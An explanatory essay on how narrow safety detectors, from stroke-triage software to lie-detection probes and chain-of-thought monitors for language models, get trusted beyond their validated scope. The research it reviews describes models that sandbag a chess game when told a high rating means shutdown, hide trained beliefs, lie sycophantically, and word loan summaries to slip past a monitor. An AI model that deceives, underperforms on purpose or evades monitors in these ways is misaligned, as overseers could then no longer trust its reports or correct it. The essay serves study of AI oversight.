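# How narrow safety tools get used beyond their validated scope

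## What a detector is validated for, and how its use goes further

Some hospitals run software that searches brain scans for a blocked artery and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's reading queue. The software only reorders the queue, so a doctor cannot rely on it to rule out a blockage when it leaves a scan unflagged. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022) reminded doctors of this limit after reports from real-world use suggested they might not know about it.

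The stroke software is a detector, a tool that examines an input, an output, an image or a model's internal state and flags a particular kind of problem. AI developers use many detectors on their own systems. A guardrail model screens another AI model's inputs, outputs or actions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and may be used to look for signs of lying. Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each detector covers one or a few kinds of problem, such as a blocked artery, a lie or an attempt to cheat on a test. The people who rely on it usually have a broader question, such as whether the patient is well or whether the model is safe to release.

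### What validation measures

To validate a detector, its makers collect cases whose true status they already know, keep them out of the training data, run the detector on them and count how often it is right and wrong. These cases are the test set, and they always come from a particular population, such as patients at certain hospitals or transcripts from certain models. Most detectors produce a score and flag cases that score above a threshold someone has chosen, so the counts also depend on that threshold. A lower threshold catches more real problems but sets off more false alarms.

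Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector flags at the chosen threshold, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random real problem above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on any one threshold.

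The FDA authorised the first stroke triage tool, Viz.ai's ContaCT, in February 2018. Viz.ai had tested it on 300 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which showed a blockage. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy that summarises FDA files, reports a sensitivity of 87.8%, a specificity of 89.6% and an AUROC of 0.91, which means the tool missed about one blockage in eight and flagged about one clear scan in ten. This is useful for a tool that speeds up a queue. In 44 correctly flagged cases, the alert went out an average of about 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes by the usual route.

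A detector's validated scope is the set of failure types, users, populations and settings for which someone has tested it and found that it worked. A scope statement is the maker's written account of what the tool does and does not cover. ContaCT had one from the start. The trade magazine Endovascular Today reported at the time that doctors should not rely on the application alone "to make or confirm a diagnosis". Medical regulators attach legal weight to the use a maker declares, which US rules call the intended use and UK and EU rules call the intended purpose. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) lists the elements of an intended purpose in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*: the device's function, its target users, its clinical context and how its outputs should influence decisions. Off-label use means using an authorised product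 for a purpose, patient group or setting outside its declared use.

A headline score can make the validated scope look wider than it is. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a lie detector on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a large one. The test set combined lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told unprompted, and only 122 of the large model's 2,928 deceptive responses were unprompted. On unprompted lies alone, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector, so the 0.98 should not reassure anyone worried about models that deceive without being told to.

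Many detectors are never tested on new data. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) covers 25 years of research on software that detects human deception in text. Of the 6,136 models in that literature, researchers had tested only 24% on new data.

### Four ways of leaving the validated scope

A detector validated on one type of failure may miss another. Makers of stroke software design and test it for particular arteries, and the FDA warned that a product may not cover every vessel in the brain. A clot in an uncovered artery looks like the same disease to a doctor, but the software hasn't been tested on it. Lie detectors for language models can have the same problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four language models instructed to deceive users about simple factual statements. The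 probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out statements with the same sort of lie, but 0.67 on three other sorts. In these, a model denied knowing an answer to a user with harmful intent, gave a different answer from its usual one under similar pressure, or contradicted its established description of itself. On the changed answers, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

More training data often made these transfer scores slightly worse while the in-scope score kept rising. Goyal and colleagues think the extra data may have tuned the probes to features of one kind of lie. The results in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. A deception probe reached only 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on each of the three target behaviours scored 0.869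 or better, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned to detect something else.

**A detector may be used in a new population or setting** while its target stays the same. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and about 88% of its alerts were false. All the patients came from one network of hospitals, so the figures may differ elsewhere. For lie detectors built for language models, the new setting can be just a change of format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe that learned to separate true from false using standalone statements about cities and translations.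 The probe can struggle when the same kind of content appears inside a chat, so the researchers built a version adapted to chats.

Viz.ai never ran a reader study, which would have compared doctors' readings with and without the tool. Its reason, as Innolitics quotes it, was that the device had no diagnostic output apart from the notification. That is a fair reason for a triage tool, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and a patient whose blockage the tool misses just isn't moved up the queue. But if the tool is used in place of the radiologist, a blockage it misses goes undiagnosed.

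AI developers may be tempted to use a detector for training as well. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises developers to avoid, other things being equal, training written reasoning to "look nice". A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful while the model has not been rewarded for passing its checks. If developers use the monitor's output as a training reward, the model can learn to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it goes on to do, and test results from before the change no longer apply.

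**A clear result read as "safe".** A detector gives a clear result when it flags nothing. After a clear result from the stroke software, a patient may still have a blockage that the tool missed, a blockage in an artery it does not cover, or any other brain disorder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed for missed cases when it used a monitor to find models cheating on its evaluations. Its staff checked the monitor against cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed, then reported its counts as lower bounds, since there could be cheating that the monitor had not flagged.

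A single use can go beyond a tool's validated scope in more than one way. A doctor who treats an unflagged scan as normal is diagnosing with a tool meant for ordering the queue, and is also taking the lack of a flag as a sign of safety.

Using a tool outside its validated scope is not always a mistake, and it can be sound if someone has checked that the tool works there. US clinicians remain free to use medical products outside the label, as the news outlet BioWorld noted in its report on the stroke letter, and tools sometimes work on things their makers never tried. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families and scored it on seven models with hidden goals. The probe's median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for an earlier probe trained only on answers about which country a city is in. The broader training data may explain the gap, but the newer probe also reads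 more of the model's layers and more of the text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

### When the scope shrinks on its own

A detector can also lose part of its scope when what it monitors changes, even if its users and code stay the same. Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model needing to write that reasoning down, and models need to do this less and less. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task a model can complete without any written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. The latest jump was larger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past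 problems of about 6 minutes.

In the institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. A validation result for such a monitor therefore needs a date and the name of the model. Users may well not notice when the result no longer holds. Participants in the MHRA's workshop similarly worried that lay users of medical AI may not recognise that a product has drifted outside its intended purpose.

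### Automation bias, and why silence is the harder problem

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated tool's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert or recommendation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drug treatment. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

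In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured omission errors with 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events on the instruments but failed to announce 6 out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and the instruments could not, and they estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Overall, though, the aided group responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.7 against 83.7.

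Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a similar pattern among 120 medical students, who prescribed from lists that each contained one dangerous error. The students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without software, 8.3% when the software flagged it, and 77.8% when the software didn't flag it. In that last group, each scenario also contained a false alert about a safe medicine, which may have raised the figure by drawing attention away from the real error.

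For a narrow tool, omission errors are more serious than commission errors. A commission error requires an alert, which a narrow tool raises only about its own subject, and the user can check what was flagged. An omission error follows from silence, which gives the user nothing specific to check. A narrow tool is silent nearly all the time about failures outside its scope, even when it works perfectly, so better engineering within that scope will not help. If users lose track of what the automation "is and is not taking care of", as *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* puts it, they can take the tool's silence to mean that it checked for those failures when it did not.

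The experiments are only indirect evidence about narrow detectors. The flight aid and the prescribing software missed some events of a kind that they otherwise caught, whereas a narrow detector never catches what lies outside its scope. Users who know that scope might compensate for its limits better than these students did, but users who do not know it may do worse, because they never see the tool fail. Lyell's students, who were not told which errors the software checked, resemble the second group more closely.

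The medical evidence on professional readers is also limited. Sánchez describes ten breast-screening readers whose median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed, but calls the result a "signal" because the study was small and its test set was deliberately rich in errors. The evidence on AI oversight has a different gap. Goyal and colleagues measured how poorly a probe detects unfamiliar lies when nobody is relying on it, so their figures show how many lies the probe misses but not how many of those a human overseer would miss too.

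## What a clear result from a narrow detector can show

How much a clear result shows depends on which failures the detector catches and how common each type is. In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. Forty of the bad outputs are type A failures, which the detector's makers designed it to find, and the other 60 are of other types. The detector catches 90% of type A failures and 10% of the rest, and it wrongly flags 1% of good outputs.

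It therefore flags 42 bad outputs (36 of type A and 6 others) and 99 good ones. Of the 9,859 outputs it clears, 58 (0.59%) are bad. A random output had a 1% chance of being bad before the check, so a clear result cuts that chance by about two fifths. Most of the drop is in type A, whose rate falls from 0.40% to 0.04%, while the rate for the other types falls only from 0.60% to 0.55%. A user who thinks the 90% detection rate applies to every failure would expect only 10 bad outputs among those cleared, or 0.10%, which is about a sixth of the true rate.

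Improving the detection of type A failures would barely lower the rate of bad outputs among those the detector clears. Even if it caught every type A failure, 54 bad outputs would still get through, and the rate would be 0.55%. Raising its catch rate on the other types from 10% to 20% would stop slightly more bad outputs, but a headline score for type A would not reflect that improvement.

### Adding a human reviewer

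Suppose a person also reads the outputs, and someone fixes every failure the tool flags. Let h be the share of failures the person catches without the tool, c the share the tool catches, and v the share of failures missed by the tool that the person catches when the tool is in use.

Without the tool, a share 1 − h of the failures gets through. With it, the share is (1 − c)(1 − v), because a failure now has to get past both. The tool makes things worse when the second quantity is larger than the first, which happens when

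v < 1 − (1 − h)/(1 − c).

If the tool and the reviewer catch failures independently, v equals h for a reviewer who is as careful with the tool as without it, and any gap between v and h measures lost vigilance. With h at 50% and c at 42%, the threshold is 14%, so the reviewer would have to become very careless before the total number of missed failures rose. For the uncovered types alone, c is 10% and the threshold is 44%, so a small loss of attention would increase the number missed. For type A, the threshold is below zero, so the tool helps even if the reviewer stops looking.

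| Failures that get past both checks | No detector; reviewer catches 50% | Detector; reviewer catches 50% of the rest | Detector; reviewer catches 30% of the rest | Detector; reviewer catches 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Other types | 30 | 27 | 37.8 | 48.6 |
| All | 50 | 29 | 40.6 | 52.2 |

In the 30% column, total failures fall from 50 to about 41, but uncovered failures rise from 30 to about 38. Anyone who counts only the total would call the tool a success and miss this increase. Skitka's flight-simulator students showed a similar pattern, in that they gave more correct responses overall but missed more of the events the aid failed to announce.

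Miss rates from Lyell's experiment with medical students can replace the invented figures. If those rates held no matter what the prescribing software covered, it would have to flag about 41% of all errors for the students to miss no more than they would without it. If it caught 10% of some class of error, the students would miss about 71% of that class, compared with 49% without software. The false alerts in that experiment may make the harm look worse than it is.

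### When the assumptions fail

People do not fix everything a tool flags. In the example, only 42 of the 141 flags are real, and a reviewer who is used to false alarms may dismiss some of the real ones. If reviewers dismiss half of the real flags, the tool's effective catch rate falls to 21% and the threshold for overall harm rises from 14% to 37%.

Independence is also doubtful, because some failures are hard for both the detector and the reviewer to catch. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a reader of breast X-rays who uses software that marks suspicious features. If the reader and the software search separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when they tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose the invented reviewer, paying full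 attention, catches 50% of all failures but only 35% of those the detector misses. Then about 38 failures get through instead of 29. That is still fewer than the 50 that get through without the detector. Correlation alone can't make the tool harmful, because a reviewer who stays just as careful still catches everything they would have caught without it. But this reviewer starts at 35% rather than 50%, so a smaller loss of attention would take them below the 14% threshold.

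The overlap can be measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it, which divides the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means independence, and anything higher means shared blind spots. For the invented reviewer, the corresponding ratio is 65% divided by 50%, or 1.3. Measuring it properly requires the reviewer to work without seeing the detector's result, since a reviewer who sees it first is no longer an independent check.

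Replacing the person with a second AI model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Users can also misjudge the overlap. Someone who reads an output, finds nothing wrong and then gets a clear result may treat these as two separate reassurances, even though both relied on the same surface signs. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their model, AI help impairs decisions when the harm from using its information badly exceeds the benefit of what it adds to the person's existing knowledge. With moderate overlap, a weak but informative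 AI can leave people worse off than no AI.

The example also depends on knowing the mix of failures. If type A made up 80% of the bad outputs, 26 would remain after the check; if it made up 10%, 82 would. The mix can't be worked out from the flags alone. Six flagged failures of other types could be a tenth of sixty or all of six, and only testing the detector on those types can show which. Even a well-tested tool's results can mislead if the mix of cases in the test differs from the real one. In a numerical example from Strigini and colleagues, the reader and software together miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cases are difficult, and 18.9% in the field, where a tenth are.

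In the same example, cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy cases, which make up 90% of the field mix, lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases when the software fails. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a detector is most useful for catching failures people would otherwise miss.

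Finally, failures differ in severity. In the 30% column above, the tool prevents about 17 type A failures but lets through about 8 more of the other types. If failures of the other types are on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as type A failures, total harm goes up even though the number of failures goes down.

### Why a reviewer might check less

Economists have a standard explanation for why protection makes people less careful. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) models a person who decides how careful to be by weighing the effort against the expected loss from an accident. When a regulation lowers the risk and also makes extra effort less useful, the person rationally makes less effort, which offsets part of the benefit. In this model, the risk ends up higher than it was without the regulation only under strong assumptions about how risk and effort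 are related. Net harm becomes more likely if people overestimate the protection.

The particular danger with a narrow detector is that reviewers will overestimate it. In the worked example, a reviewer who knows the true figures expects 58 failures among the cleared outputs and can justifiably be somewhat less careful. A reviewer who applies the 90% figure to all failures expects only 10, and so underestimates how often careful reading will find one by a factor of about six. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) makes the related argument that a high benchmark score raises trust in a model without making it safer on problems outside its instructions.

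Better tools may make this worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, includes a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as AI quality rises, so a stronger algorithm can make the person and AI together perform worse. People may also make less effort even when they don't trust the tool much. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight but still made less effort when the AI was confident.

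Human-factors researchers use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring a machine too little, though *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that some consider the concept controversial. One difficulty is that checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. It becomes a fault when the machine reliably detects one problem and the person stops checking for others.

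A reviewer who knew the detector's scope could leave type A to the tool and spend the time saved on other kinds of failure. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, provides some support for this. AI improved human performance more in experiments where people and AI divided the work, though other differences between those experiments may explain the result. The approach also requires that checking for type A can be separated from the other checks. A reviewer who looks for every kind of failure in a single reading can't skip that reading without also skipping the search for the other kinds.

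### The dispute over risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk in one way because a safety measure has reduced it in another. It is easy to confuse with risk homeostasis, the stronger hypothesis that people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the two and reports, in the rest of its title, that compensation is "at best partial".

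The closest historical parallel to a narrow detector is the child-resistant medicine cap, which the United States required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and an upward shift in children swallowing other painkillers. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi developed the explanation that parents left awkward caps off or trusted "childproof" bottles too much, and then grew careless with medicines that had no such caps. The equivalent of that carelessness for a narrow detector would be more failures of the types it does not cover. Viscusi acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

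By contrast, staff at the regulator, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the caps had cut child deaths from aspirin and oral prescription medicines by up to 45%, saving about 700 lives. The two findings are partly compatible, because the commission counted deaths rather than poisonings and left out products without caps. Its estimate also depends on a projection of how many children would have died without the caps, and the commission was judging its own policy.

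Later work on cigarette lighters weakens the case for overestimation. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, gave 200 people lighters with a child-resistant feature. Participants thought the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the lighters' safety.

The best-known claim is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had offset the benefits of new car safety standards by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept from HIV prevention, says his results have since been proven wrong. Viscusi's review calls the evidence inconclusive. It cites one author who found more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and a 2003 study of seat-belt laws that found no offsetting behaviour. Some recent AI papers do not mention this dispute. *Alignment Backfire*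 (2026) presents risk homeostasis as an observation about populations and Peltzman's result as its standard example, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) states that operators use safety technology to "equalize their risk tolerance".

There is even less evidence that protection against one risk leads people to take more of the risks it doesn't cover. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task where it gave them no protection. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis that found only limited evidence of harm from helmets on the road.

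Compensation seems to depend on circumstances. A review by Hedlund, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), names four: how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. A busy reviewer with a detector's score on the screen may well meet all four. However, clear results do not always reassure people. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) discusses a meta-analysis of patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill, though how patients feel about their health may be a poor guide to how professionals check their work.

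The critics have a good case against the claim that safety measures usually backfire overall. In a similar debate about nuclear plants, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might reduce security. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments call for careful planning but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. For failures outside a detector's scope, though, even partial compensation does harm, because the tool provides so little protection there. In the worked example, a drop in the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 43% is enough to cause harm.

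Male circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV, but a woman could mistake it for a sign that her partner is HIV-negative. According to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, models predicted fewer infections in the whole population, but women who made this mistake could face a higher risk than before if condom use collapsed. The randomised trials found little or no such change in men's behaviour, possibly because participants had received intensive health education.

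## Tests of AI detectors on failures they were not built for

The worked example assumed a detector that caught 10% of the failures outside its target type. To measure that figure for a real tool, researchers run a transfer test. They sort examples by failure type and train the detector on some of the types. They then score it on the types left out of training and on new examples of the types it trained on. If it does much better on the familiar types, its performance depends on having seen that kind of failure before.

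Two other scores help explain why a detector does worse on failures it was not built for. Researchers can train a second detector directly on the new failure type to find out whether there was anything to detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used this method to show that its probe had missed signs of sandbagging present in the activations. The same probe did better on two versions of an insider-trading task, scoring 0.874 and 0.706. Researchers can also ask a language model with no special training whether a transcript contains a lie. If a trained detector can't beat that baseline on new lies, its training gave it no advantage on them.

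A transfer test can provide the catch rates needed for the arithmetic. But as with Goyal and colleagues' probes, nobody relied on the detector in these experiments, so they measure only the detector's performance.

### Training on half the lies and testing on the rest

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether lie detectors work on kinds of lies they were not trained on. Researchers had often trained earlier detectors on lies they had scripted, and the team suspected that this explained why the detectors transferred poorly. They therefore built 12 settings in which open-weight models produced the lies themselves, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

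In the factual settings, a model states a belief when asked neutrally and then contradicts it under pressure, for instance while playing a family's public-relations representative. In a sandbagging setting, a chess-playing model reads in its prompt that a rating above 1200 means permanent shutdown, and it picks a worse move than the best one it can find. In another setting, a model learns from examples that a star marks the correct answer. When the researchers put the star on a wrong answer, the model chooses it and writes a justification that never mentions the star. The settings also include sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its stated belief to agree with the user.

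The team then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to judge whether the model in a transcript had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models scored when prompted without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor more kinds of lie in the training data closed the gap. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples.

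The drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.75 is worse in practice than it looks. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of the lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about one in twelve.

Detectors mostly transferred to failures that resembled the ones they were trained on. Those trained on one type of sycophancy did reasonably well on other types. Training on a task where models denied being able to handle ASCII art helped with the chess sandbagging, since both involve a claimed inability. But detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

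Larger models did much better with no training. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about the transcripts. Models of every size also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The near-perfect scores call for some caution because another AI model, GPT-5, supplied the labels, and two language models may agree about a transcript for reasons unrelated to deception. Some settings also put the instruction to lie in the prompt, where any reader of the full transcript can see it.

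Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure to transfer:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. The process that writes the justification may not "know" that the star decided the choice, in which case the model is inventing a plausible reason and hiding nothing. Training it to report a lie then asks for information it does not have.
- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in an answer may switch because of how the question was framed, without any aim of misleading the user.
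- The setting may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may, for as long as it plays the part, hold the company's view of a product recall.

A detector could still score well on familiar lies by learning what the setting looks like, picking up agreement in the sycophancy cases and denials of ability in the sandbagging cases. This explanation fits the pattern of resemblance, but the team ran no experiments on the models' internals to decide between it and the alternatives. They also used a lightweight fine-tuning method, and acknowledge that full retraining might generalise differently.

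### Doubts about the labels

About a quarter of the labels in this experiment changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. The original labels had relied on signals such as a model changing its answer after the user expressed a view, but models sometimes change their answers at random. In the setting where models judged their own earlier statements, 46% changed. GPT-5's judgments were also imperfect, agreeing with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time on samples of about ten examples per type.

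Random errors in the labels would have lowered the scores on both familiar and unfamiliar lies, so they can't by themselves explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.75. Systematic errors could, because if the labels for one setting actually track agreement with the user, a detector can learn to find agreement, score well in that setting and fail everywhere else.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. They want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, but they think researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be planning to deceive its owner, or may only have learned that whining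 opens doors. One way to tell is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can similarly vary a language model's circumstances and see whether its behaviour adapts.

One example is a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have worked out how to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The transcript doesn't show which, so it can't be used to judge whether a deception detector that flags nothing here is right.

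Some researchers avoid the question of strategy by testing for lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, a study from AISI, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models that other teams had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything that contradicted what they said. They also checked part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which Kretschmar and colleagues had found that lie detectors transferred poorly between types of lie. In a setting built on multiple-choice questions, an AI checker disputed the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the responses labelled as lies may have been correct answers.

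Labelling mistakes like these can raise or lower a detector's score. A detector scores lower if it correctly ignores a sincere error that was labelled as a lie. If all role-play is labelled as lying, the score rises for a detector that has only learned to recognise role-play.

### Why some lie detectors seem to transfer well

The strongest evidence that detectors can work on cases unlike their training data comes from a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. Apollo trained the probe on simple factual sentences, such as one about the size of the blue whale. The model received each sentence twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe scored above 0.96 on datasets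 such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, both of which are very different from simple factual sentences.

Later work has reduced that result without overturning it. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and found that Apollo's released code set the threshold differently from the written method. The code used scores for individual tokens (pieces of words), while the written method used an average over each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on a role-playing dataset, down from 96%, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The correction does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

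Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, and it averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict known facts, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about known software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suspect that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, as the model did here by telling the truth.

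The same probe on the same model ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending on the test. Even with accurate measurements, a team could have reported excellent transfer if it had tested the probe only on the game, or called it useless if it had used only MASK.

Two other studies help explain the spread. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies had the same format, however, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Sycophancy had more in common with the other kinds in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, so chat training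 may have caused the separation. A developer who wanted to reuse a lie detector would therefore need to know how similarly the model represents the new lies and the old ones, which is hard to tell from what the lies are called.

How a lie arises also matters. Cooney and colleagues compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned a hidden behaviour in training. To address the problem of knowing what a model believes, they built 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while their answers deny it. Some, for example, assume the user is a woman and use feminine grammar in French translations, but when asked, say they don't know the user's gender. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 0.50.

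| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe could still partly distinguish lies from honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chats, and at that threshold its balanced accuracy was 0.52. If it still flagged 1% of honest answers, it was catching about 5% of the lies, close to the bell-curve estimate. Anyone using the probe as a check would have seen almost no responses flagged.

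To find out why the probes had failed, the team instructed an ordinary model to conceal its belief about the user's gender in the same way. The two probes had scored similarly on the standard test but failed for different reasons. The Apollo-style probe again did no better than chance at its threshold, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version and lost accuracy only when the behaviour came from training.

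A fourth detector, a GPT-5.5 Pro judge that read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, maintained a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. The test favoured this detector because the researchers had kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the model's belief.

Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors generally did better on more capable models. This may partly explain why probes on small models look so poor, though the trend covers only prompted lies.

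Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools that help auditors decide where to look, which requires only moderate accuracy. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Anyone who treats an all-clear from a detector as evidence of safety is relying on the strong hope.

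### Guardrail models

Some developers have proposed using probes as guardrails that recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *False Sense of Security* that simple methods based on short runs of words performed about as well. Using datasets cleaned of harmful meaning, they traced the probes' success to trigger words and patterns in how instructions are phrased. Such a probe could miss a harmful request in unusual wording, even though it was built to detect harmful requests.

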